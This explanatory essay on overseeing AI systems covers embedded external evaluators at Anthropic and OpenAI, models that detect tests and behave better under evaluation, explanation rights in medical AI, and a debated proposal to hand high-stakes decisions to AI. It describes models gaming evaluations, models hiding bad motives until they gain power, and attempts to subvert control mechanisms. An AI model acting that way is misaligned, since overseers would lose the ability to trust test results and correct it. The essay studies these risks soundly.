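AI's closest counterpart to medical peer review is a small group of outside evaluators to whom companies have recently given access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

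Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with access to internal tools similar to what the company's own risk teams have. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. These terms are better than earlier ones. Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which relied only on the company's internal report, but it neither vetoed nor redacted the review.

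METR published its first assessment under closer access in November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much like a patient, the public therefore hears an expert's conclusion but cannot check the reasons for it.

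Other details show how much depends on the company's goodwill. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners answer to a regulator and a bank cannot remove them. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

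Even so, METR has publicly disagreed with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A second opinion in medicine is useful in the same way, since a cardiologist may agree that a patient can go home today and still think that the first doctor missed an early sign of disease.

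OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announces assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

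In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the pilot programme fell far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot doesn't meet this pledge, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

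These evaluators can tell an overseer how far to trust the system that wrote a plan, much as a medical board tells a patient that a surgeon is fit to practise. None of them will be there to check the plan itself when she reviews it.

### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a language model can sometimes detect from the wording or setting that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

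A clean test record can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model often suspects that it is being tested. Imagine a model that would do something harmful in 1 per cent of real cases but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, its chance of passing 1,000 test cases without a failure would be about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be excellent evidence of safety. If it suspected a test in 960 of those cases, only the other 40 could reveal the harmful behaviour, and it would have a 67 per cent chance of passing them all.

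This is the worst case, since a model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and may behave well whether or not it is. But Apollo reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. A clean result from a model that suspects a test is therefore weaker evidence than doctors get from a good trial.

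Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason outsiders should do more than test a finished model shortly before its release. Another is that a model can do damage while the company is still using it internally. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses the model.

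Evaluators can learn more by examining what a model did in real work, which is partly why they are embedded. This check can still fail, because a model that suspects any task could be a test may behave well until it is sure that nobody is testing it.

### A right to an explanation that nobody has defined

Some laws already give people a claim to explanations of AI systems' recommendations. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines a radiologist whose software gives a spot on a lung scan an 87 per cent probability of being malignant and highlights the parts of the image that mattered most. The patient asks why the computer thinks it's cancer, and the radiologist realises she doesn't know.

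The European Union's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to give affected people clear and meaningful explanations of decisions the systems influence. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, adds a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions "based solely on automated processing." Neither law specifies what counts as a meaningful explanation in a clinic. An amendment has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

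Ankolekar points out that the GDPR may give patients a weaker claim to an explanation when a doctor makes the final decision, as is usual, because the decision is then no longer purely automated. Yet the doctor's review may have changed little or nothing. In a mammogram study that Ankolekar cites, wrong suggestions from an AI drew radiologists of all experience levels towards the wrong diagnosis.

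The explanation may also be false. Many methods reconstruct a model's reasons after it has produced an answer, and the result can sound plausible without matching what happened inside the model. Ankolekar proposes telling patients what the system recommends, its level of confidence and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Clinics would then check whether patients could answer questions about these points. The proposed disclosures are similar to the D.C. Circuit's list, but the court chose not to require a test of comprehension.

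American patients may be entitled to hear about the AI only if its use is material, the same test *Canterbury* applied to risks. In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, Mello, Char and Xu (2025) note that doctors seldom mention other software that guides their decisions, such as programs that read heart traces. But they cite surveys in which 60 per cent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and 63 per cent said it was very true that they would want to know.

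### How an AI system differs from a doctor

Another doctor can usually follow what a patient's doctor did. An AI system may know more than any person in several fields at once, so its overseer can't always find a human expert to check its reasoning. The model may also be unable to put the real basis of its answer into words, whereas a doctor's explanation simplifies something the doctor understands.

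Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two doctors each choose the worse of two treatments in 100 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 10 cases, and when they agree they will be right almost 99 per cent of the time. If two copies of a model also make 100 errors each but share 80 of them, they will be right about 92 per cent of the time when they agree, barely better than the 90 per cent of either alone. The same error can also appear on the same day in every hospital that uses the model. But once someone finds it, the developer can correct every copy, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of doctors.

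Checking outcomes works best when bad results appear soon and people can still correct them. If a system makes 200 decisions a day and a kind of error takes a month to show, the system will have made about 6,000 by then. If the error takes two years to show, as a hidden security flaw might, it will have made 146,000. Surgeons also make irreversible decisions, but one at a time, and removing the wrong kidney harms one patient. A decision about a power grid or a new model's training affects far more people, and some decisions may leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

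In other respects an AI system should be easier to check than a doctor. It can explain the same point ten times without getting impatient or keeping anyone waiting. It can also check the overseer's understanding by teach-back, as long as someone else writes some of the questions.

An overseer can also question an AI system in ways no doctor would tolerate. She could present the same plan to 50 fresh copies, each without access to the others' answers, and see whether the recommendation changes when the plan is described in terms of its successes to half of them and its failures to the other half. If 30 recommend the plan and 20 oppose it, the confident explanation she first received depended partly on chance. Even if all 50 agree, they may share the same mistake.

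She can guard against that by asking a rival system, ideally from a different developer, to argue against the plan. Debate has improved human judgement only modestly so far, but it would be cheap to use on an AI system's most serious proposals, whereas a patient can hardly ever hire a second doctor to search for flaws in everything the first one says.

All these advantages depend on someone using them, and a company that wants quick approvals can use the same patience and fluency to wear down an overseer's objections. The disadvantages, which are the knowledge gap and the shared errors, are there from the start without anyone choosing them.

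### The case for handing decisions to AI

Some people think that human sign-off will eventually do more harm than good. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided they reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. Such systems could be more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and could respond to threats that develop too quickly for any human to decide what to do.

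The best reason against requiring human approval for every decision is that if a much wiser system reached a correct conclusion that conflicted with what most people believe, they might not believe it, or not care. The requirement would then prevent the system from doing better than human judgement in exactly the cases where human judgement is worst. Bentham's Bulldog is mainly thinking of moral questions that philosophers have disagreed on for decades, such as which future populations would be best.

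The argument also works for ordinary decisions. Suppose 990 of a system's 1,000 proposals are good, and its overseer endorses 90 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones, like the more discriminating overseer described earlier. She will stop 7 bad proposals and 99 good ones. Her veto is worth having only if the average bad proposal would do at least about 14 times as much harm as the average good one would do good. That may easily be true of a power grid but is probably false of most office work.

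Bentham's Bulldog opposes handing power to today's AI systems because their preferences are too inconsistent. They would first have to show that they are aligned, coherent, open to changing their values, good at philosophy and intelligent enough for the decisions in question. They should also succeed at lower-stakes tasks, such as running a company, and people should spend a period making the biggest decisions in consultation with them. Bentham's Bulldog responds to the fear that people would lose control of their future by arguing that representative democracy already hands decisions to others, and that people could keep control of the resources nearest to them.

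The main difficulty is knowing when a system has met these conditions. The evidence could come from consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where the system could misbehave, or from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, if it becomes good enough to reveal the model's motives. A model that recognises tests could fake the first kind of evidence. Running a company well doesn't settle the matter either, because a system with bad motives would have a strong reason to run it well until it had more power. The handover would also still require a human endorsement, more important than any before it, because someone would have to judge this evidence.

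The comparison with democracy is also weaker than it looks, because voters can remove their representatives. A patient who tells her doctor to take over can likewise change her mind later, complain to the medical board, or sue. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a full handover would eventually mean giving AI systems control of the legal system. If people did that and then found they had misjudged the systems, they might be unable to reverse the decision.
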